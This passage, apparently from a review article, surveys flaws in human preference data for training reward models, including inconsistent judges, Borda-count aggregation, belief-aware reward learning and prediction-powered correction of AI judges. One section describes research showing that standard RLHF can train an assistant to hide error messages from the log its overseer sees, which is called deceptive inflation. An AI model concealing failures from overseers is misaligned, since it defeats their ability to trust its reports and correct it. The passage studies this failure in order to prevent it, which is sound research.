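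In other cases people do have relevant values but work out their answer only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995 as the construction of preference. One sign is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. Two developers could therefore learn opposite preferences from the same people if one collected choices and the other ratings. Another sign is that people decide differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. A constructed preference still carries some information because it reflects considerations that matter to the person, but a different question might have brought out others.

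### What repeated questions can reveal

To illustrate the third step of the argument, suppose that many judges each compare A with B once, A always appears first, and A wins 75% of the time. At least four situations would produce this result, and a second round of questions would distinguish between them.

| What lies behind the 75% | Judges who give the same answer twice | A's win rate if B appears first |
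|---|---|---|
| Three judges in four firmly want A, the rest firmly want B | 100% | 75% |
| Every judge leans toward A and picks it 75% of the time | 62.5% | 75% |
| Half the judges firmly want A, the rest click at random | 75% | 75% |
| Nobody has a preference, but judges pick the first response 75% of the time | 62.5% | 25% |

A reward model would learn a score gap of 1.10 from the first round in every case. Repeating the question separates firm preferences from the rest, but only swapping the order of the responses distinguishes a weak preference for A from a habit of picking whichever comes first.

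An estimator can make some progress without repeats by pooling each judge's answers to different questions. Some models include a reliability parameter for each judge, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such extensions could in principle accommodate the inconsistencies they found. But they argue that a judge with no preference and a judge who follows the wording need different treatment, which a single noise term can't provide. Pooling also requires an assumption about how a judge's answers to different questions are related.

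Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. Researchers can ask the same question later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or ask several questions about the same underlying value and see whether the answers are consistent. Answers that change over time point to non-attitudes, sensitivity to wording points to constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order points to judges who take shortcuts.

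Even a small repeat test can be useful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They often reversed their choice when they had first called a response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one response was "much better".

Still, these checks measure stability, not validity. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect when judges interpret "helpful" differently but each apply their own interpretation consistently. The checks also can't detect a bias that all judges share. For example, a judge who always picks the longer response will pass both a repeat test and an order test. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical test of whether labels behave as if there were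 one shared truth or several valid readings. This helps detect differing interpretations but not a shared bias, because labels with a shared bias also behave as if there were one shared truth.

### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

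That figure overstates the problem because the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, and a judge who scores different responses differently isn't being inconsistent. In 44 of those 65, the prompt and the model that wrote the response were also the same. The researchers sorted these 44 by hand into four kinds of response, each needing a different remedy.

| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested remedy |
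|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference at all | A standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: built on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the instrument or screen the judges |
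| Genuine preference: a real view, perhaps unsettled | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The examples are striking, but the counts are weak evidence. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it, so all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, predictably ended up in that category. They also acknowledge selecting cases for being inconsistent, so the counts can't show how common non-attitudes are among answers in general.

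The other dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words and compared each person's two ratings. The ratings were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

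Large gaps were much more common for the reactor prompts (24%) than for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone else might disagree. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but averaging over many judges removed the effect of wording, and the average ratings were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3). For the reactor prompts, the averages still differed by 15 points (79.6 and 64.7).

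### Filtering out inconsistent judges

The paper's best-known results come from a different measure, which Ghafouri and colleagues call the inconsistency ratio. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each judge and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the judge's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same judge's ratings

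A ratio well below 1 means the judge gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The researchers read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The researchers reported that judges with below-median ratios rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other judges did. The 18.6% of flipped verdicts mentioned earlier also comes from this measure. They take both results as evidence that inconsistency pulls verdicts toward leniency rather than adding random noise.

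Both numbers need correcting. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, and dropping the less consistent half moves the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points. To get verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five judges per prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but the 11 flips came from dropping the more consistent judges.

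Even 11.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would flip if the researchers dropped half of the judges at random. Some would, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of the set to fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the middle of their harm scale.

The ratio itself seems more worrying, because it doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves.

 

The prompts within a theme range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful judge should give them very different ratings. A judge who rated every prompt correctly, and would give the same ratings again, could easily have a ratio near 1, while one who rated nearly everything on a dangerous theme close to 100 would have a low ratio and look consistent. This may partly explain why judges with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful.

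Filtering is also a post-hoc correction. Ghafouri and colleagues asked judges no new questions for this analysis, which was possible only because Li and colleagues had every judge rate every prompt. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Filtering could also do harm by removing judges who are sincerely more lenient. Irving and Askell accept removing judges who give poor data only if the filter doesn't introduce too much bias. Li and colleagues treat the disagreement in the same dataset as a record of differing values, and found that models predicted the ratings better when adapted to individual judges.

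### When the question creates the preference

If people construct their preferences while answering, a better question may just produce a different preference rather than a truer one. Supporters of redesign largely concede that this is a serious problem for their case. Kern and colleagues note that if each tweet has one true label, the differences in labels between their screens are errors. But if the judgments from each screen are equally valid, changing the screen changed what the researchers were measuring. Their data can't show which is the case. Ghafouri and colleagues write that in many domains the preference doesn't exist before the question, so it can shift and is partly formed by the asking.

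Irving and Askell have a partial answer. They describe their goal as engineering rather than science because they want the best version of what people want, not a record of how people ordinarily choose. Their standard is what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the answer someone would give with every relevant fact, unlimited time and a warning about their own biases. That is a reason to prefer judges who have read both responses carefully, but much less of a reason to prefer two screens to one. Irving and Askell themselves doubt that the idea is well defined for real people. The risk is greatest when researchers train judges to choose as their statistical model assumes, because a better fit then doesn't show that the model has captured what people want.

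The objection does refute the claim that redesign uncovers preferences that already existed. But it gives no reason to stick with existing data, which also came from a question somebody designed. Kern and colleagues suggest varying the instrument so that no single design determines the result. Developers can then put more trust in preferences that stay consistent across designs and treat the others as uncertain.

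Defenders of standard models have a different reply, based on random utility. In a random-utility model, each option's appeal has a fixed part, its score, and a part that varies from one occasion to the next. On this view, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference for A, and the model predicts that their answers will vary. Ghafouri and colleagues often accept this reading, but not for people who have no preference or who respond to wording or order.

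Responses to wording or order can do more harm than random clicks. Suppose 60% of judges have an opinion, 90% of them prefer A, and the rest click at random. A then wins 74% of the time instead of 90%, and the score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. The reward model underestimates how much people with opinions prefer A, but it still ranks A first. Responses to wording or order can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example where A's win rate fell from 75% to 25% when B came first.

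The random-utility reply also depends on which contexts are averaged to get the 75%. If A wins 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another, the average is 75% only when both wordings are equally common. A dataset using only the first wording would give a score gap of 2.20, and one using only the second would give 0.41. To measure a weak preference across contexts, defenders of standard models also have to collect judgments in more than one context.

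### Cost and the limits of human judgment

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that the simplest validity check adds 5–10% to the cost of collection. In this check, judges see 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. A version that also tests rewordings adds 15–25%. The full program roughly doubles the cost, because it includes a retest after one or two weeks, comparisons between cultural groups and interviews with judges.

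Repeating a small share of items suits some workforces better than others. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per judge, so if 5–8% of items are repeats, each judge must complete roughly 190 to 400 items. That is reasonable for long-term contractors, but the people in Kern and colleagues' experiment labeled at most 50 tweets each. With 20 repeats, a judge's measured consistency has a standard error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to distinguish the consistency rates of 62.5% and 75% in the example above.

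Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on what the checks find. The break-even calculation showed that a small number of unbiased judgments can be as useful as a huge biased dataset, but repeating a question doesn't make the answers unbiased. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question how little checking would still be useful.

Some errors would remain even with unlimited money. Irving and Askell list four reasons why people may not give correct answers: they are biased, they lack specialist knowledge, some problems take more thought than they can manage, and the right answer may depend on the customs of a particular community. Better questions can reduce some biases, but someone without medical and legal training can't reliably say whether an injury was malpractice, however clear the question is.

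Irving and Askell hoped to get around this with debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one was more truthful and useful. They tried informal versions with human experts as the debaters. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson judging it live believed the lying debater because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate on another question, the judge could interrupt and ask for explanations, and every judge identified the honest debater. These two informal debates are weak evidence that a change of format can sometimes make up for a judge's lack of knowledge.

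Irving and Askell expected debate to help judges above some threshold of ability and to mislead those below it, and they didn't know which group most people belong to. For questions that people can't judge well in any format, they recommended not relying on the answers and training AI systems to express uncertainty instead.

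## The case for better models of existing feedback

A developer can model how people get answers wrong instead of setting those answers aside. Supporters of this approach point out that people make mistakes under any interface. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a language model's summaries, and better wording can't give evaluators expertise they lack. Developers also already hold large sets of comparisons that are inexpensive to reanalyze, and they often can't go back to the original judges. Finally, researchers can test an explicit model of error on choices that weren't used to fit it and, if it predicts them well, use it again on other datasets.

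The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for error in a simple way, by treating every choice of the lower-scoring response as random noise. Supporters of better models want to replace this assumption with a description of how people actually choose.

### Inferring preferences from mistaken choices

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats this behavior as roughly optimal will infer that the person values smoking. Evans and colleagues instead tried to infer people's values, beliefs and biases together.

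The main bias they modeled is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k at 1 per day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. But the person also prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

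The same thing can happen on a walk to lunch. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a donut is worth 6. The donut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. With k at 1 per step, the café is worth 10/6, or 1.67, at the start and the donut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café is worth 3.33, so the walker goes in. Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

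Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates how likely the observed route is under many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and random noise, then weighs the combinations using Bayes' rule. In one test, a walker ended up at a donut shop on two trips out of three and took the long way to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

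Evans and colleagues then showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% (±7 percentage points) inferred a preference for the café, which is compatible with an even split. The walker was fictional and had no real preference to infer, so the comparison tests only whether the program reasons as onlookers do. A few choices also rarely settle which explanation is correct. In another test, onlookers who didn't know how much the walker knew favored explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences over temptation.

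### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

In robotics and driving, judges often compare short clips of behavior. The usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip, a sum known as the partial return:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(rewards in clip 1 − rewards in clip 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results,

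regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Here V is the total reward from a given situation onwards under the best possible behavior. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before a crash. In the other, the car is heading for a crash at first but ends up with only a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −4 and a scrape has a reward of −1.

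| Clip | Rewards in the clip | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the car that is about to crash, while the regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the car that scrapes a wall but escapes. If judges follow regret, an estimator based on partial return will misinterpret their choices. To explain a 98% win rate, it has to score the scrape about 4 points above uneventful driving, so from this pair alone it would learn that scraping a wall is good.

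Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the partial return model. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model learned near-optimal driving more often, but with 181 or more, both models always did.

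The data collection contributed to these results. Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards as dollar amounts and removed those who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. They also collected a second round of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than random driving with only the first round.

The regret model helps less with single chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both clips start in the same situation, have predictable results and end the task. Two complete answers to one prompt fit this description if the conversation stops there. The difference matters more for long conversations and for assistants that carry out multi-step tasks. But regret is harder to compute, because V depends on the rewards being learned.

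The regret model also assumes that judges imagine perfect behavior after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with the judge's belief about what the AI system can do. In the paper's example, a judge chooses between a short road along a cliff edge and a longer, safer one. A judge who imagines a perfect driver will prefer the cliff road, but a system trained on that preference may drive off the edge. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about the system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. An estimator that ignores these beliefs can wrongly infer that a judge likes cliff roads when the judge chose one because they assumed the driver was capable.

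### Pooled judges and the Borda count

The models so far describe one person, but preference datasets combine many. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

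With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate against the others. This is because the model's loss is lowest when each response's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins. A response that the model scores higher always has more predicted wins, so ranking by score matches ranking by average win rate.

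Suppose students ask a chatbot how to pay for college, and it has three possible answers. A covers merit scholarships, B covers merit scholarships and the Pell Grant, and C covers only the Pell Grant. From best to worst, 60% of the students rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scholarships | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
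| B: both | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: grant | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C head-to-head, but B gets the highest score because it has the highest average win rate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a known weakness of Borda counts. The fitted scores put B about 0.31 above A, implying that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The majority could also change the result by misreporting its preferences. If it claimed to like B least, A would come first with an average win rate of 60%, ahead of C with 50% and B with 40%.

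This outcome isn't obviously bad, since B is a sensible compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking matches average utility when hidden context affects every response in the same way, as simple random noise would. But even with unlimited data, the estimator's ranking depends on which responses the developer included. If C had never been an option, A would have come first.

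Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to fit a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version of their method, distributional preference learning, each response has a mean score μ and a spread s, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, the categorical one, gives each response a probability of having each of several possible scores.

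The categorical version can reproduce every win rate in the college example. It could give B a score of 2, C a score of 1, and A a score of 3 with probability 60% and 0 with probability 40%. The developer would then see that A divides people, and a cautious developer could compare the responses by their low-end scores and choose B. But comparisons show only which response people prefer, not by how much, so the win rates would be the same if A's higher score were 10 instead of 3. That change would raise A's mean from 1.8 to 6, well above B's.

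Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which some judges had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained the reward model on both parts together, without labels showing which criterion each judge had used. They then gave it pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response higher. The cautious versions of the method compared responses by the first percentile of each response's scores.

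| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

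The richer models were worse than the standard one until the researchers used them cautiously. The categorical version then roughly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The experiment tested only reward models, not assistants trained with them, and the models date from 2023.

The method also helped with diagnosis. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores the text itself explained. In the mean-and-spread model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer with an old dataset could treat a low share as a warning that something important is missing. Still, the missing information here was which question each judge had answered, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer who had recorded it could train a separate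 model for each question.

Another approach, proposed in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), alternates between inferring the true preference in each comparison and estimating how reliable each annotator is. It assumes that a true preference exists, although according to the paper this need not be a single objectively correct answer.

The assumption is reasonable if judges disagree because some are careless, but it could do harm in the college example. If the majority's answers are treated as true, the 40% minority counts as right on only one pair in three. A method that weights judges by reliability would then discount the students who most need the grant. Li and colleagues instead assumed that disagreement in their harm ratings reflects differing values.

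### What the judge saw and believed

Judges also make mistakes because they don't see everything the AI system does. In an early experiment, people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback to the wrong behavior. A developer who knew what they believed could treat that feedback as approval of grasping.

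*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this idea mathematically. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the judge sees. The judge forms a belief about what happened and chooses according to the expected value under that belief.

Suppose the judge values doing nothing at 0, a failed installation with a visible error at −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error at −6. Doing nothing and hiding an error both leave the log empty. If the judge thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, the expected value of an empty log is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. The judge will therefore prefer an empty log to a visible error about 99% of the time. Standard RLHF then trains the assistant to hide its errors, although the judge considers a hidden error the worst outcome.

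Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant wastes effort proving that it did well. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an advisor on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They proved that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, any suboptimal assistant produced by standard RLHF must show at least one of these failures. The result also covers DPO.

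A developer who knows the judge's beliefs can sometimes undo the damage. The comparisons show that the empty log is worth 4.4 more than the visible error, which puts the empty log at −0.6. If the developer also knows that doing nothing is worth 0, the hidden error must be worth −0.6/0.1, or −6. A small mistake about the judge's beliefs does limited harm here, since assuming 12% instead of 10% gives −5. Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result, provided the feedback is enough to determine the values.

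Often the developer doesn't know the value of doing nothing. The data then fit equally well if doing nothing is worth −1 and a hidden error is worth +3, because 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 is also −0.6. An assistant trained on those values would hide its errors, even though the model of the judge was exactly right.

Lang and colleagues tested the approach with simulated judges on four versions of two installation tasks. Standard RLHF found the best behavior in none of them, while learning that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. They attribute the remaining failure to this kind of ambiguity. Their theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the successful cases, and they consider that success luck.

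A developer cannot realistically know a judge's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. The scores contain no information about how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, so the data are compatible with a reward function that assigns them positive value.

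Adding one more block with the same features as the flawed one solves the problem, if the evaluator notices the vulnerability this time. The evaluator took the earlier block to be valid and safe, so the difference between the two scores is the value the evaluator places on a vulnerability. The calculation works only if the developer knows what the evaluator noticed in each case. It also depends on a new judgment, so the improved estimator needs a well-chosen addition to the data.

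For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features and beliefs from the internal representations of a large AI model. The features would only need to be rich enough to express the evaluator's concepts, not copy them exactly. Their paper is theoretical, and they present this as a preliminary proposal.

### How accurate the model of the person must be

No model of human error will be exact, so the case for this approach depends on how much harm small mistakes in the model do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both discouraging and encouraging results. They studied demonstrations, in which people perform a task, so their results may not apply directly to comparisons.

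Hong and colleagues prove that, in tasks with continuous actions such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, except that holding one particular set of values would make this person vastly more likely to take precisely the actions in the dataset. Those actions are therefore strong evidence for that set of values, but a developer using the model would infer quite different ones.

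This person is contrived, since their odd behavior happens to match the recorded data. Hong and colleagues showed that under a smoothness condition, the error is limited:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when people's behavior depends more sharply on their values. Roughly, the condition rules out people who switch to chocolate as its value rises and then back to vanilla as it rises further. Under this condition, halving the error in the model halves the upper limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues admit that the condition fails even in some simple navigation tasks.

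Their experiments support the encouraging answer. In simulations of people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics of a task or were still learning it, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and used the recordings to infer where each player was trying to land. The inferred landing site became more accurate as they moved their model from near-perfect play towards the recorded play.

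The Lunar Lander test made the task easier than it would be in practice. Hong and colleagues built the improved models by mixing in more and more of a program trained to imitate the ten players, so each step was certain to bring the model closer to the behavior they treated as the truth. A developer who adds a new bias to a reward model can't be sure the change will bring it closer to real behavior. Reusing a correction is also risky, because the same change of screen had opposite effects in the two hate speech experiments.

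### Better predictions and better values

A model can predict people's choices well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and colleagues give the example of a smoker. Under one model, the person loves cigarettes; under another, the person wants to quit but gives in. Both could predict the next cigarette equally well, and they differ only in whether they treat smoking as a mistake. But an assistant trained on the first would offer a cigarette, while one trained on the second would help the person quit. Lang and colleagues note that researchers can't learn both a person's values and how the person makes choices from behavior without further assumptions.

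Supporters of better models can reply that the standard model, Bradley-Terry, also assumes what counts as a mistake, but leaves the assumption implicit in its noise term. An explicit model at least lets other researchers see the assumption and argue about it. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it doesn't show that any particular one is right.

The force of the objection also depends on why the developer consults people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for judges. They may provide evidence about some fact, extend the designers' judgment, or, as representatives of the public, have authority to decide how the system should behave. If judges are providing evidence about whether code is secure, correcting for the vulnerabilities they miss is clearly an improvement. If they are extending the designers' judgment, the designers can check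 a correction against their own views. But if the judges have authority, a developer who "corrects" their choices is overruling them. Coyne recommends separating the dimensions of a judgment and choosing the suitable role for each, which would also help a developer decide where a model of error is appropriate.

Testing whether a model has learned people's values requires evidence beyond the choices it was fitted to. Knox and colleagues had taught participants the rewards, so they could measure how well the learned driving behavior scored on them. Siththaranjan and colleagues knew which responses were harmful. A chatbot developer usually has no known correct answers to compare against, but could ask some of the judges to reconsider their choices with more time and information, then check whether the model predicts their revised answers better than their original ones. This would require new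 judgments, but far fewer than replacing the dataset would.

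## The case for combining a random sample with a model

A developer can use a small set of trusted judgments to correct a model's average as well as to test the model. The model labels every comparison, people label a random sample of them, and the developer adjusts the model's average by its average error in the sample. Because the sample is random, the correction works however wrong the model is.

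The model is often an AI judge, a language model prompted to pick the better response. Its choices are surrogate labels, cheap substitutes for human judgments. A reward model trained on old preference data could also supply these labels, so a developer can still use data it no longer trusts.

### Correcting the average error

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons between response A, from the new version of its assistant, and response B, from the old one. An AI judge picks A in 60% of them. The developer draws 400 comparisons at random and shows them to people, who pick A in 54%. On the same 400, the AI judge picks A in 61%, so it overstates A's win rate by seven points. Subtracting seven points from 60% gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

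The human labels alone would have given 54%. The corrected figure is lower because the AI judge favors A slightly more often in the sample than in the full list, which suggests that the sample favors A by chance.

In general, let y_i be 1 if a person would pick A in comparison i and 0 otherwise. Let g_i be the model's prediction and π_i the chance that the developer selects the comparison for human labeling. With N comparisons in all,

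estimated win rate = (sum of g_i over all comparisons + sum of (y_i − g_i) / π_i over the sampled ones) / N

The second sum is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the model's total error, so on average it equals the sum of y_i − g_i over all comparisons. Adding the first sum cancels the predictions and leaves the sum of the human answers, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is useless. For example, an AI judge that picked A every time would give A a win rate of 100%. If that was too high by an average of 46 points in the sample, subtracting the 46 points would give the human figure of 54%.

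As before, the selection probabilities must be known and above zero. The model also must not be trained on the labels used to correct it, because its errors on those labels would be smaller than its errors on the rest of the data. A developer that wants to train the model on the 400 labels can use cross-fitting, which means splitting the labels into groups and, for each group, measuring the errors of a model trained on the other groups.

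### From business surveys to AI judges

Survey statisticians worked out how to combine a random sample with a model long before language models existed. Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman published the generalized regression estimator in 1976, and Särndal's 1992 textbook with Bengt Swensson and Wretman, *Model Assisted Survey Sampling*, helped make it standard. The model was usually a regression on something the agency knew about every unit, such as the size of a firm's workforce. Särndal's approach uses a model for prediction, as Royall's side of the old dispute did, but relies on random sampling for validity, as Neyman's did. Unlike in Little's calibrated Bayes, the analyst doesn't have to build the selection design into the model, because the weighted errors account for the design afterward.

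In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to social scientists who use language models to label documents. Their method, design-based supervised learning, replaces each document's label with g_i, plus the weighted error if the document was sampled, and then uses these corrected labels in an ordinary regression. A researcher could use it to study whether hate speech varies with the age of the person posting.

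The correction is needed even when the model's labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, surrogate labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common certain categories were in real datasets, using 100 expert labels for each. On misinformation, the language model labeled 77.6% of the texts correctly, but its estimate of the overall rate was off by 9 points. The correction removed this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On toxicity, the language model was only 56.6% accurate and its estimate was off by 34.8 points. The correction still removed the bias, but its typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for expert labels alone.

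Also in 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference in *Science*. The method applies the same correction to machine-learning predictions in many fields, and most later work on AI judges builds on it.

### When the correction saves labels

A poor model doesn't bias the corrected estimate, but it can make it less precise than the human labels alone. The variance formula given by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, shows when this happens. With m human labels and a win rate near 50%, the human labels alone have a variance of about 0.25/m. If the AI judge has labeled many more comparisons than people have, the corrected estimate has a variance of about

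(d − b²) / m

where d is the share of comparisons on which the AI judge and people disagree, and b is the gap between their win rates. The correction therefore helps only if d is below about a quarter. In the example, b is 0.07, so b² raises the threshold by only half a percentage point. The threshold is stricter for lopsided contests. If people pick A 90% of the time, the human labels alone have a variance of 0.09/m, and the AI judge must disagree with people on fewer than about 9% of comparisons.

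A tuned version, known as PPI++, avoids the loss by giving the predictions a weight λ:

estimated win rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI judge's rate overall − AI judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate from the human labels alone. The term in parentheses averages to zero over random samples, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. The best λ is approximately the slope from a regression of the human labels on the AI judge's labels, so this estimator is closely related to Särndal's.

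With the best weight, the combined estimate has 1 − ρ² times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the AI judge's labels and the human labels. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) point out in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* that ρ² is therefore the share of human labels saved. The table applies these formulas to the example with 400 human labels, which alone give a standard error of 2.5 points.

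| Disagreement with people | Standard error, plain correction | Best weight λ | Standard error, tuned correction | Labels saved by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.8 points | 0.36 | 2.3 points | 12% |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 0.51 | 2.2 points | 25% |
| 15% | 1.9 points | 0.72 | 1.8 points | 49% |

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weight λ from the same small sample. Zhou and colleagues found the resulting bias negligible, but a bad estimate of λ can cancel a small gain.

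### Tests on chatbot comparisons

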